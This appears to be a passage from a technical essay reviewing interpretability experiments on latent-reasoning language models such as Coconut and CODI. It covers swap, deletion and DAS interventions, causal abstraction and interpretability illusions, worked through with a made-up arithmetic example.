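In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the replacement test on Coconut versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They swapped latent states between questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and did the same with written reasoning.

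| Model | Written: accuracy before and after | Written: answers changed | Latent: accuracy before and after | Latent: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

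Latent states from the wrong question barely lowered accuracy, but written reasoning from the wrong question reduced two models' accuracy to roughly the 25% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's latent states are placeholders.

That is a reasonable conclusion for these models on MMLU, but I would not extend it to arithmetic. The models had learned to use latent steps on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, so I would not expect their latent states to hold anything useful about exam questions. Many MMLU questions also test recall, which may not need intermediate results. And without a deletion test, we can't tell whether these models depend on their latent positions, as RoT does, or bypass them.

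A second set of experiments tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts, meaning surface cues that predict the answer in the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 8B on a version of MMLU in which C was the correct option about 75% of the time. On a balanced test set, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on normal data.

Another experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a passage related to the correct answer placed before each training question. The trained model scored almost 100% when the test passage pointed to the correct answer, 13% without a passage, and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without such passages stayed slightly above 60%.

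Coconut can learn shortcuts, but it is less clear that latent steps make it more prone to them. Zhang and colleagues note that errors caused by the misleading passage jumped from 20% after the first epoch, when the model still wrote out its reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced latent steps. By then the model had also seen the biased data twice, so the extra training could explain the jump. Training a written-reasoning model on the same data for just as long would help separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues describe their account of why Coconut relies on shortcuts as largely speculative.

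Shortcuts can also make a swap look better than it should. Suppose most training problems have a recruiting rate of 2, and the model has learned to triple the team size whatever the rate is. Moving $S_1 = 10$ into (3, 5, 2) still gives 30, as predicted. With (3, 5, 4) as the base, the prediction is 10 × 5 = 50, but the model would still answer 30. The model also answers 24 to (3, 5, 4) without a swap, where the correct answer is 40, so an experimenter who keeps only problems that the model solves would discard this base and never notice the shortcut. Experimenters can guard against this by checking whether the remaining problems still cover all recruiting rates.

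### One latent step at a time

The experiments so far changed all the latent states together. Li and colleagues replaced one state at a time with zeros, let the model recompute the later steps, and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, this changed 10 to 20% or more of the answers in several models, depending on the step. On CommonsenseQA, the rate was mostly below 10%. Answers generally changed more often in Coconut models than in CODI models of the same size, and some models were most sensitive to steps in the middle of the chain.

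These rates count any change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another, so they don't measure lost accuracy. The comparison between the two datasets is also rough, because a slightly disturbed model can easily pick the same answer again from CommonsenseQA's five options, whereas a GSM8K answer can be any number.

The results for RoT raise the possibility that replacing a state with zeros shows only that the model needs an ordinary state there. Li and colleagues partly checked this on the Llama version of CODI by comparing six replacements, including the average state over all steps, the average for the step being replaced, and versions with added noise. The weaker replacements changed fewer answers, but the same steps stood out. The average for the step being replaced is the most useful of these because it leaves a typical state in place.

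They then measured how a change at one step spreads to later ones. For each pair of steps $t < s$, they zeroed the state at step $t$, decoded the answer from step $s$, and compared the probabilities with those from an unchanged run:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{zeroed at } t}\big)\Big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. Here it is averaged over the tokens of the correct answer, with the model given the earlier answer tokens each time. Six steps yield 15 pairs of steps, which form the influence graph.

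In models that write out their reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps, compared with the 33% (5 of 15 pairs) expected if all pairs had equal influence. The share was markedly lower in the latent models, and in Coconut the strongest connections often ran from an early step directly to the last one.

This is consistent with step-by-step calculation. If the third latent state holds $S_1$ and the fifth holds $S_2$, as the experiment on the team problem suggested, the hypothesized algorithm predicts a connection that skips the fourth. But a strong connection from the third state to the fifth doesn't confirm the algorithm, because $W_{3,5}$ measures how much the answer probabilities change when the third state is missing, not whether $S_2$ changes from 16 to 20 when $S_1$ changes from 8 to 10.

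Li and colleagues also stopped the latent phase early and recorded the first step at which the model could give the correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, the share of solved problems levelled off after a few steps, while on GSM8K it often kept rising up to the sixth. A problem counts as solved once any step up to that point gives the right answer, so the share can't fall, and some of the rise may come from having more attempts.

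### Restoring the original answer

Aswal and colleagues also ran a test in which a generic signal can't explain success. They used clean-into-corrupted patching, but instead of altering a number, they took the corrupted run from a partner problem with a different answer. For a site $s$, they define recovery as

$$\mathrm{IE}(s) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

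Both terms measure the distance from the clean run's answer probabilities, one with the patch and one without. As with Liang and Pan's lift, 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The partner's run already has ordinary latent states, so any recovery must come from something specific to the clean problem.

The formula gives these values for the GPT-2 models when applied to the average divergences that Aswal and colleagues report:

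| Model and task | All prompt positions patched | All latent positions patched |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, graph search | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Coconut, arithmetic | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| CODI, arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Pause-token, arithmetic | 0.54 | 0.43 |

On arithmetic, the latent positions of Coconut and CODI, unlike those of RoT, carry content that matters for the particular problem. The pause-token model's positions also carry some, which fits the idea that ordinary layers can do useful computation at those positions.

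Patching one latent position at a time recovered less. In Coconut, each of the first four positions recovered between 0.35 and 0.40, and the sixth recovered 0.07. This could mean that several states hold the same value, or that different states hold different parts of the calculation.

As in Liang and Pan's patches, recovery doesn't identify the content, which could be the 8, the 16 or the finished answer.

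### Directions that affect the answer

To find out where in a latent state the influence lies, Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in which a small change would most affect the loss. At latent step $t$, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the state on many problems. A singular value decomposition then gave the $k_t$ directions that account for 95% of these gradients. If $B_t$ has these directions as its columns, the intervention is

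$$h \leftarrow h + (\alpha - 1)\,B_tB_t^{\top}h.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the part of the state that lies in the subspace, and setting $\alpha > 1$ amplifies it. The control is a random subspace of the same size.

| GPT-2 model, arithmetic | Average size (of 768) | Intact | Subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 127 | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 122 | 30.8% | 9.9% | 28.9% |
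| CODI | 36 | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Pause-token | 142 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 26.4% |

For Coconut, removing a sixth of the dimensions did nearly as much damage as removing the latent steps, while removing the random subspace did almost none. For CODI, the loss was 6 points, compared with about 16 from removing the latent steps.

The mixed-stage model is the exception. Deleting its latent steps raised accuracy by 8 points, but damaging them lowered it by 21. So the answer depends on these states when they are present, even though the model is more accurate without them.

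The projection $B_tB_t^{\top}$ has the same form as the one in DAS, but the gradient method searches for directions that affect the answer rather than for a single variable. Every variable the model uses affects the answer, so these directions can come from any of them.

A state with two coordinates, the team size $a$ and the recruiting rate $b$, illustrates the difference. The answer is $a(1+b)$, so it changes by $1+b$ for each unit of $a$ and by $a$ for each unit of $b$. Across all 1,000 team problems with numbers up to 10, the direction with the most effect on the answer is about (0.49, 0.87), which mixes the two coordinates. Swapping along this direction from a team of 10 with a rate of 3 into a team of 8 with a rate of 2 gives about 8.9 members and a rate of 3.6. The answer is then 41, whereas swapping only the team size would give 30.

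A larger subspace would contain both coordinates, so swapping it would move both numbers. It could also include directions that are the same for every problem, such as a signal to begin the answer, because changing that signal would affect the loss. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that their subspaces show where the model is sensitive but don't show what the directions mean.

The subspaces could still help set up DAS. In GPT-2 CODI, the subspaces at neighbouring steps overlap only weakly in the arithmetic task, with an average squared similarity of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports learning a separate DAS subspace for each step. One could also restrict the DAS search to the gradient subspace, which has only 13 to 64 dimensions at each step of this model, and check whether some smaller part of it changes only $S_1$.

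### Can an unneeded state still have influence?

Aswal and colleagues object to classifying latent states as simply used or unused. A network can have several circuits that produce the same answer, so it may use its latent states when they are present but still produce that answer when they are removed.

In the graph search task, deletion had almost no effect on Coconut, but amplifying the gradient subspace by a factor of 100 changed 34.4% of Coconut's answers and 49.4% of the pause-token model's. Amplifying a random subspace changed only about 1%. For CODI, the rates were 1.2% for the gradient subspace and 0.9% for a random one, so there is little sign of hidden influence.

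Amplification moves Coconut's states far from anything the model normally produces, which makes the result less convincing. The part of the state in the gradient subspace normally has about 2.6% of the state's length, and after amplification it is 2.6 times as long as the whole original state. At a factor of 25, where it is about two thirds as long as the original state, only 2.4% of answers change. But a random subspace of the same size should hold about 12% of the length, so amplifying it makes a much larger change and still has almost no effect. Coconut therefore does seem able to respond to the gradient directions in particular, which makes the result more convincing.

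On arithmetic, large amplification is not informative. Amplifying by a factor of 100 changed 40.0% of CODI's answers when applied in the gradient subspace but 94.4% when applied in the random one, presumably because the random change was so large that it disrupted the whole computation. At a factor of 1.5, the gradient subspace had the larger effect, changing 17.7% of answers compared with 7.6% for the random one.

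I think the objection is right about deletion. If accuracy stays the same without the latent steps, the model doesn't need them, but it may still use them. A swap can detect this use. Suppose the model answers 24 when the third state is missing, because it can add 3 and 5 itself, but answers 30 when that state is swapped in from a problem with a team of 10. In that case, the model takes the team size from the latent state when one is available.

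However, this objection doesn't support the hypothesized algorithm. A model's response to a greatly amplified direction shows that the state *could* affect the answer. But under the algorithm, replacing an ordinary state for 8 with one for 10 should give 30. If ordinary swaps have no effect, the response to amplification is not evidence that the model follows the algorithm.

### Which control answers which doubt

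Deletion and average states need no matched pairs of problems, so it makes sense to run them before any swaps. The comparison models cost more, because someone has to train them, and are most useful once a swap has succeeded. For the team problem, the controls would work as follows:

| Doubt | Control | Result that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The model may not need its latent steps | Delete them, and also compare the intact model with one trained to answer directly | Accuracy falls, and the intact model beats the direct one |
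| Any ordinary state might do | Replace each state with the average for its step | Accuracy falls |
| The state may matter for something other than $S_1$ | Swap in states with the same $S_1$ and with a different one | 24 with the same value, 30 with the different one |
| A learned swap may succeed by accident | Swap a random subspace of the same size | The model rarely answers 30 |
| The logit lens might find an 8 in any model | Apply it to the base and pause-token models | It finds the 8 much less often there |
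| Ordinary layers may do the work without the loop | Run the same swap at the pause-token positions | The model rarely answers 30 |
| The model may rebuild the 8 from the prompt | Block attention to the 3 and the 5 after the swap | The model answers 30 more often |

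## When a high score does not show that the algorithm is there

A learned swap could turn 24 into 30 on nearly every held-out pair of team problems without showing that the model follows the hypothesized algorithm. The alignment map may itself do the calculation that the algorithm assigns to the network, or the learned directions may push the answer further than the model's own states do. The swap may also create a state that the model never produces. The evidence for all three problems comes from small classifiers and ordinary language models, not from models with latent steps, so applying it to Coconut and CODI is an inference.

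### An alignment map that does the calculation

DAS only rotates the state, but causal abstraction allows any invertible function of it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
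2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The team problem illustrates the idea of the proof. By condition 2, the network's state on (3, 5, 2) identifies that problem uniquely. An invertible function can therefore put $S_1 = 8$ in the first coordinate and a complete record of the problem in the others. A swap from (4, 6, 3) combines a 10 in the first coordinate with the record of (3, 5, 2). No input produces this combination, so the function's inverse can map it to any state not already assigned to another combination, and condition 3 provides such a state that makes the network print 30.

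With numbers from 1 to 10, the 1,000 problems and 19 team sizes give 19,000 combinations, of which only 1,000 occur without a swap. For the other 18,000, the map works like a lookup table filled in with the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to output them.

The theorem also covers recursive interchange interventions. Testing whether $S_2$ responds to a swapped $S_1$ would therefore not expose a map of this kind.

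A latent chain with all its passes written out is a deeper network, so the theorem should apply to it wherever the conditions hold. Condition 2 is less certain for a single latent state. Sutter and colleagues prove that it almost surely holds for transformers with random weights when all positions in a layer are taken together, but only conjecture that it holds for one position. Condition 5 fails for the GPT-2 version of CODI on GSM8K, but experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this does little to prevent high scores when the algorithm is absent.

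They first trained a small three-layer network on the task with two pairs of objects, and compared two kinds of alignment map, rotations and a reversible neural network. With rotations, IIA for the two equality variables fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

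Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives or says something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The hypothesized algorithm has one yes-or-no variable for the order of the names. With a flexible map in the middle layer, models with random weights reached 100% IIA at every size. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which fail the task even after training.

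These two tasks are easier for such a map than the team problem would be, because each swap has only two possible answers, while a map for $S_1$ would have to learn the consequences of 19 team sizes. The theorem guarantees that the map exists, but not that training would find it. For another algorithm in the two-pairs task, which copies the first object and compares later, IIA stayed near 50% with every map tested. Further tests suggest that the reversible network was too small.

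### Restricting the map and testing it elsewhere

The usual defence is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation applies the same transformation to every state, so it can't choose a separate replacement for each of the 18,000 combinations. There is also some reason to expect linear maps to find what the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that if a linear function can decode a quantity, a later part of the system can probably read it easily. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some variables need several dimensions.

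The Pythia experiments partly support this defence. For the largest model, the linear map scored close to perfect only at the end of training, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy. An eight-layer reversible map scored nearly perfectly even before training and throughout it.

But restricting the map to be linear can hide a real variable. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, and a rotation would miss a team size stored that way. Sutter and colleagues describe a non-linear representation dilemma, in which linear maps may miss variables but unrestricted maps can find any variable anywhere. They lean towards linear maps for the name task but say they can't justify this formally. Their linear maps also sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

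Testing the map on new material helps more than testing it on an ordinary held-out set. The high scores came from test inputs that were not used in training, so simple memorization of pairs doesn't explain them. But IIA was low when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from training. This is another reason to hold out whole team sizes and to test the map on the library problem.

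Generalization is also the main reason Geiger, Harding and Icard give for restricting maps. They regard the proof as a way to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but a contrived map is little help in predicting what the network will do after further training or on variants of a loosely defined task. Such predictions require the network itself to sort new inputs into the same variables.

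They also emphasize how hard the contrived maps were to learn, but this seems to apply mainly to the algorithm that copies the first object. Training found near-perfect maps for the other algorithms, so we can't rely on contrived maps being hard to learn. Repeating the search on a network with random weights, as Wu and colleagues did for Alpaca, is a better safeguard.

### When part of a state does more than the whole

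Even a single direction, the simplest linear map, can give an inflated result. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from the odd published finding that swapping a learned part of a state often changes the output more than swapping the whole state. On the CausalGym benchmark, for example, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score for a whole-state swap.

They measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the change in the log odds for a small change in each coordinate. To first order, meaning that one ignores curvature, swapping the whole state has the effect $w^{\top}\Delta$. Splitting the state into a learned part and everything at right angles to it gives

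$$w^{\top}\Delta = w^{\top}PP^{\top}\Delta + w^{\top}(I - PP^{\top})\Delta,$$

with $P$ as in DAS. The effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if the whole state has an effect of 1 and the learned part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2.

Swapping only the learned part can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state, even when the rest of the state contains no information that works against the variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz show this with a two-coordinate example. The input changes only the first coordinate, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output depends equally on both, so $w = (1, 1)$. Swapping along the variable's own direction, $(1, 0)$, has an effect of 1, the same as swapping the whole state. Swapping along the direction halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ moves the state by about $(0.854, 0.354)$ and has an effect of 1.207. The extra effect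 comes from the second coordinate, which the input never changed. The rest of the swap, $(0.146, -0.354)$, would move the second coordinate back, and its effect is −0.207.

How far a single direction can exceed the whole depends on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$. If all pairs share the same gradient direction, the largest possible ratio is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

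A ratio of 3 requires an angle of about 78.5°. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last state before the output, which allows a ratio of about 3.3. It is therefore not unusual for a part to have three times the effect of the whole.

### Changing only the objective

DAS normally minimizes cross-entropy, which favors raising the target answer's probability until it is close to 1. The network itself may never assign such a high probability. To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the initial directions and changed the objective. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and included the 1,168 task-model pairs that had enough data and a clear effect.

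At the last state before the output, swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, which is called the total effect. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, and the median ratio of its effect to the total effect was between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model. The excess persisted when DAS used up to 64 dimensions. With a squared error that penalized departures from the total effect in either direction, DAS differed from it by a median of 3.0%.

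They considered whether DAS exceeded the total effect because the whole state contains a second feature that works against the first. In CausalGym's subject–verb agreement tasks, the two subjects differ in both noun and number, as with "senators" and "minister". With new pairs that differed only in number, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases, by about as much as before, so an opposing effect of the noun doesn't explain the excess.

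Earlier in the network, the effect of a whole-state swap isn't known in advance, because other positions also carry information to the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at 18,221 sites in the six smallest models. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of them. DAS trained with squared error still overshot at these sites when the target was the total effect, but came close to the target when it was each site's own whole-state effect.

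Much of the excess at these sites comes from changes in attention. A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the changed site, even if a whole-state swap would not change their attention. When the researchers froze all later attention weights at their base values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-state swaps kept 90% of their summed effect.

### A three-step check

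Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of a whole-state swap at the same site, either alone or as its added effect when swapped together with one other region of the same layer.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
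3. If the whole-state effect isn't clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In each case, one should also repeat the learned swap with attention frozen. Their example is a half-billion-parameter model that judges a film review. The effects below are multiples of the total effect.

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Learned effect, attention frozen |
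|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Verb, layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| The word "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The learned effects alone would make the verb at layer 10 look more important than the adjective at layer 8, but the whole-state swap reverses this order. Almost all of the verb's learned effect depends on changed attention. At the last state, however, no attention is left to change, and the excess comes entirely from the geometry.

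IIA can hide such differences because it measures only which answer scores highest. If a whole-state swap already produces the predicted answer on every pair, a learned swap with three times the effect also has an IIA of 100%. When the whole-state swap fails on some pairs, the learned swap's extra effect can turn those failures into successes. This happened at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites, where DAS had a median accuracy of 0.33 and the whole-state swap had 0.16.

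Testing on held-out data doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. On test prompts from RAVEL, a set of tasks about facts on entities such as cities, DAS exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases in which a single direction could do so. But the excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction, so it is still worth testing on data less like the training data.

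### A fair reference for the team size

In all these tasks, the predicted answer after a swap is the source's own answer, so a whole-state swap should produce it. In the main test for $S_1$, however, a whole-state swap from (4, 6, 3) can also transfer the recruiting rate and give 40 instead of 30. DAS should then beat the whole-state swap, and this advantage does not indicate that its score is inflated.

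The check therefore needs pairs that share the recruiting rate, such as (4, 6, 2) and (3, 5, 2). These pairs are unsuitable for the main test, but they make the whole-state swap a fair reference for DAS because both should give the same answer, which is 30 in this example. If DAS produces the expected answer on 80% of such pairs and the whole-state swap does so on only 30%, the model's own latent state accounts for much less than the DAS score suggests.

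The whole-state score could be low even if the model follows the algorithm, for example because the next latent state holds a second copy of $S_1$. Step 1 of the check partly allows for this by including another region. In a latent chain, the natural equivalent is to swap the third state together with one other latent state and measure what the third adds.

The first-order calculation probably predicts the size of the excess poorly at an early latent step, because a swap there passes through several more runs of the whole network. The calculation was accurate at the last state before the output in nearly all models, but inside the network it ranked the sites only moderately well, and DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites. The comparison with a whole-state swap doesn't depend on this approximation, because both effects come from actual runs.

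### Dormant pathways

Inflation is most misleading when the whole-state swap does nothing at all. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a learned swap can succeed in that case. It needs two directions at right angles. One is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the inputs but later layers ignore it. The other is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but has the same value on both inputs. The misleading direction is halfway between them:

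$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

A small made-up network for the team problem shows the consequences. Its state has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$. It stores the team size in $p$ but never uses it, and $q$ is always 0. It gets $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ from the prompt and computes

$$A = (X + Y + 2q)(1 + Z).$$

The state is (8, 0) on the base input (3, 5, 2) and (10, 0) on the source input (4, 6, 3), a difference of (2, 0). A swap along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ copies only the component of this difference in that direction, which is (1, 1).

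| What the experimenter swaps | New state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (8, 0) | 24 |
| The whole state | (10, 0) | 24 |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ | (9, 1) | 30 |
| The direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ | (9, −1) | 18 |

Swapping the learned direction changes the answer by +6, swapping the remaining direction changes it by −6, and swapping the whole state doesn't change it. The network gives the predicted answer for every pair, because swapping along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ always sets $q$ to half the difference between the two team sizes. IIA would therefore be 100%, even on team sizes that DAS had never seen and on same-value pairs. Only the whole-state swap shows that the network doesn't use this state.

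Makelov and colleagues found a real example in the name task when they used DAS on the hidden layer of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. An MLP's hidden layer is wider than its output, so many directions in it are disconnected. Swapping only along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, as Tanyel and Ayvaz report, while swapping the whole MLP activation slightly increased it. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task.

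Makelov and colleagues also found the pattern in factual recall, and they suggest that it explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. They don't reject DAS. In the same name task, they found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments confirmed as part of the model's computation, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

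### The reply

Wu, Geiger and other developers of DAS dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Sutter and colleagues summarize the reply as saying that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the reply would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

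The two sides can agree on the numbers and still disagree because the made-up network can be described in two ways. In one description, it has an ignored coordinate and a dormant one. After rotating the axes, we can also describe it as having two active directions that both carry the team size and whose effects cancel exactly. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent. They consider real cancellation unlikely because, on their account, such a pair of directions would appear in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate the variable.

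If the question is whether a latent state carries $S_1$ during ordinary reasoning, the whole-state result seems more relevant than the choice of description. On natural inputs, changing the state from one for 8 to one for 10 does not change the made-up network's answer. The objection matters much less to someone who wants to control the network, because they have found a direction that works.

Swapping a latent state is somewhat less likely to give a misleading score, because $e_3$ enters the next pass at the bottom of the residual stream, where it can affect every later layer. For CODI, this is a reason to swap the fed-back vector rather than the hidden layer of the small network $g$ that produces it. Misleading scores are still possible, since Tanyel and Ayvaz worked only in the residual stream and found 4,300 sites where DAS moved the answer although swapping the whole state had no clear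 positive effect. Most of the DAS effects at these sites were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

### Distorted states in a latent chain

The made-up network also never produces the swapped state (9, 1), since $q$ is 0 on every input. Grant and colleagues study such off-distribution states in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the paper distinguishes harmless divergences, which lie in directions that don't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. For example, a swapped state might mix details of two stories in a way no prompt would. This is harmless if the later computation ignores those details. A non-zero $q$ is pernicious because it changes the answer.

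The length of the change doesn't distinguish the two. A DAS swap never moves a state further than a whole-state swap would, so the new state can have a normal length but lie in an unusual direction.

Whole-state swaps can also be misleading. The source's vector is natural by itself, but its combination with the base's prompt and earlier latent states may not be. When Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped the whole states at a review's adjective and verb in one Pythia model, the answer moved about 20% further than when they replaced the entire input. Swapping all six latent states can create the same kind of mixture, because the base's prompt remains.

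In a latent chain, a distortion can also grow. Let $\delta_3$ be the difference between the swapped third state and the state that a real problem with the required values would produce. If the model recomputes the later states, then for small distortions

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \sum_{s=3}^{t} J_{t+1,s}\,\delta_s \quad \text{for } t \ge 3,$$

where $J_{t+1,s}$ describes how state $t+1$ responds to a small change in state $s$ alone. A distortion at step 3 can reach the answer through any selection of steps 4, 5 and 6, which makes eight paths. At step 6 there is only one. Suppose each state passed on half of its distortion to every later state, always in the same direction. The distortions at steps 4, 5 and 6 would then be 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125 times the original. If each passed on only a quarter, the sixth would be about 0.39 times the original. Which of these is closer to Coconut or CODI is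 an open empirical question.

DAS could exploit this growth because its loss usually depends only on the final answer. It may find a direction that barely changes the third state but disturbs the later ones in a way that happens to make the answer 30 more likely. An experimenter who looked only at the third state would miss the problem.

One can check a swap of $S_1$ directly against a real problem. After a swap from (4, 6, 3) into (3, 5, 2), the model should continue much as it does on the real problem (4, 6, 2), which has the same team size and recruiting rate. The check compares the third to sixth latent states of the two runs, using the differences between several wordings of (4, 6, 2) as a measure of normal variation. The made-up network would fail this check because $q$ is 1 after the swap and 0 on the real problem. States far outside the normal range would be a warning, though not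 proof of a pernicious divergence, because the difference might lie in directions that the model ignores.

A possible remedy is to add a penalty to the DAS loss for differences between swapped states and natural ones. The penalty should cover the recomputed states too, since a small distortion at step 3 can become a large one by step 6. Too strong a penalty would also rule out harmless mixtures of wording, so the experimenter would have to report how IIA changes with the penalty's strength.

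Constraining only the output does not seem to be enough. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained DAS to match the source run's full next-token distribution, and it still moved the answer at 3,720 sites where whole-state swaps had no clear positive effect.

The penalty is harder to apply to $S_2$, because there is no natural state to compare with when a swap has no matching real problem. Sources such as (4, 6, 4) avoid this difficulty.

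## How to interpret partial alignment

Suppose an experimenter swaps the third latent state between 100 pairs of team problems to test whether it holds $S_1$. The made-up results below use the base (3, 5, 2) and the source (4, 6, 4) as an example pair.

| Model's answer after the swap | In the example pair | Number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual answer | 30 | 60 |
| Base answer | 24 | 30 |
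| Source answer | 50 | 5 |
| Any other answer | 26, for example | 5 |

Suppose the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.60, swapping a random subspace succeeds on 7% of pairs, and the model solves 85% of real problems with the required numbers. The alignment is then partial, because the IIA is far above the 7% control and far below the 85% ceiling.

The score doesn't show what went wrong in the other 40 swaps, since it would be the same if all 40 had given the source answer or scattered numbers. Here, three quarters of the failures are base answers, so in most of them the model kept using the old team size of 8. It could have got the 8 from the prompt or from another latent step, or it may not use the third state at all on some problems. The counts narrow down the possible causes, but further tests are needed to separate them.

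### Six causes and their tests

| Cause | Typical failures | Test | Result that supports the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old value reaches the answer by another route | Base answers | Also swap the part of the prompt's cache that holds the team size | More swaps succeed |
| Several latent steps share the variable | Base answers, or mixtures such as 26 and 28 | Swap neighbouring steps together | More swaps succeed with each added step |
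| The state also carries other variables | Source answers | Insert a state from (2, 6, 5), which has the same $S_1$ | The answer changes from 24 to 48 |
| The swap damages the computation | Other answers | Insert a state from (2, 6, 2), which differs only in the addends | The answer is no longer 24 |
| The model can't do the required arithmetic | Other answers | Give the model the real problem (4, 6, 2) | It fails there too |
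| The algorithm is wrong | Any, but in a regular pattern | Compare the failures with a rival algorithm's predictions | The rival predicts the failures as well as the successes |

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, ran several of these tests on latent reasoning models. In one of their problems, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13. If the swapped-in state comes from a problem in which 11 red balls remain, the predicted answer becomes 11 + 8 = 19. They replaced parts of the key-value cache, the current hidden vector, or both. They counted a swap as successful if the model gave the predicted answer the highest probability among a short list of candidates. The list usually had four, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time.

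In several cases, a low or middling score became almost perfect when they changed what they swapped:

| Model | Original swap | Success | Changed swap | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI (GPT-2) | Last latent position | 20.3% | Last three or more positions | 98.4–100% |
| Sim-CoT-style model (GPT-2) | Last latent position | 51.6% | Last two positions | 99.5% |
| Model with a variable number of latent steps | Latent cache | 27 of 48 | Latent cache and hidden vector | 47 of 48 |
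| Model with 8 billion parameters | Latent cache | 0% | Prompt cache | 100% |

(Sim-CoT is another method of training latent reasoning models. Ding and colleagues trained their own version.)

The scores of 51.6% and 27 out of 48 look similar to the invented 60%. In both cases the hypothesis about the variable was fine, but the swap left out part of what carried it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the relevant numbers reached the answer through the prompt. Swapping the prompt's cache was enough even before the first latent step, so the model may have already computed the answer by then, or it may have read from the prompt again later. Ding and colleagues can't tell which.

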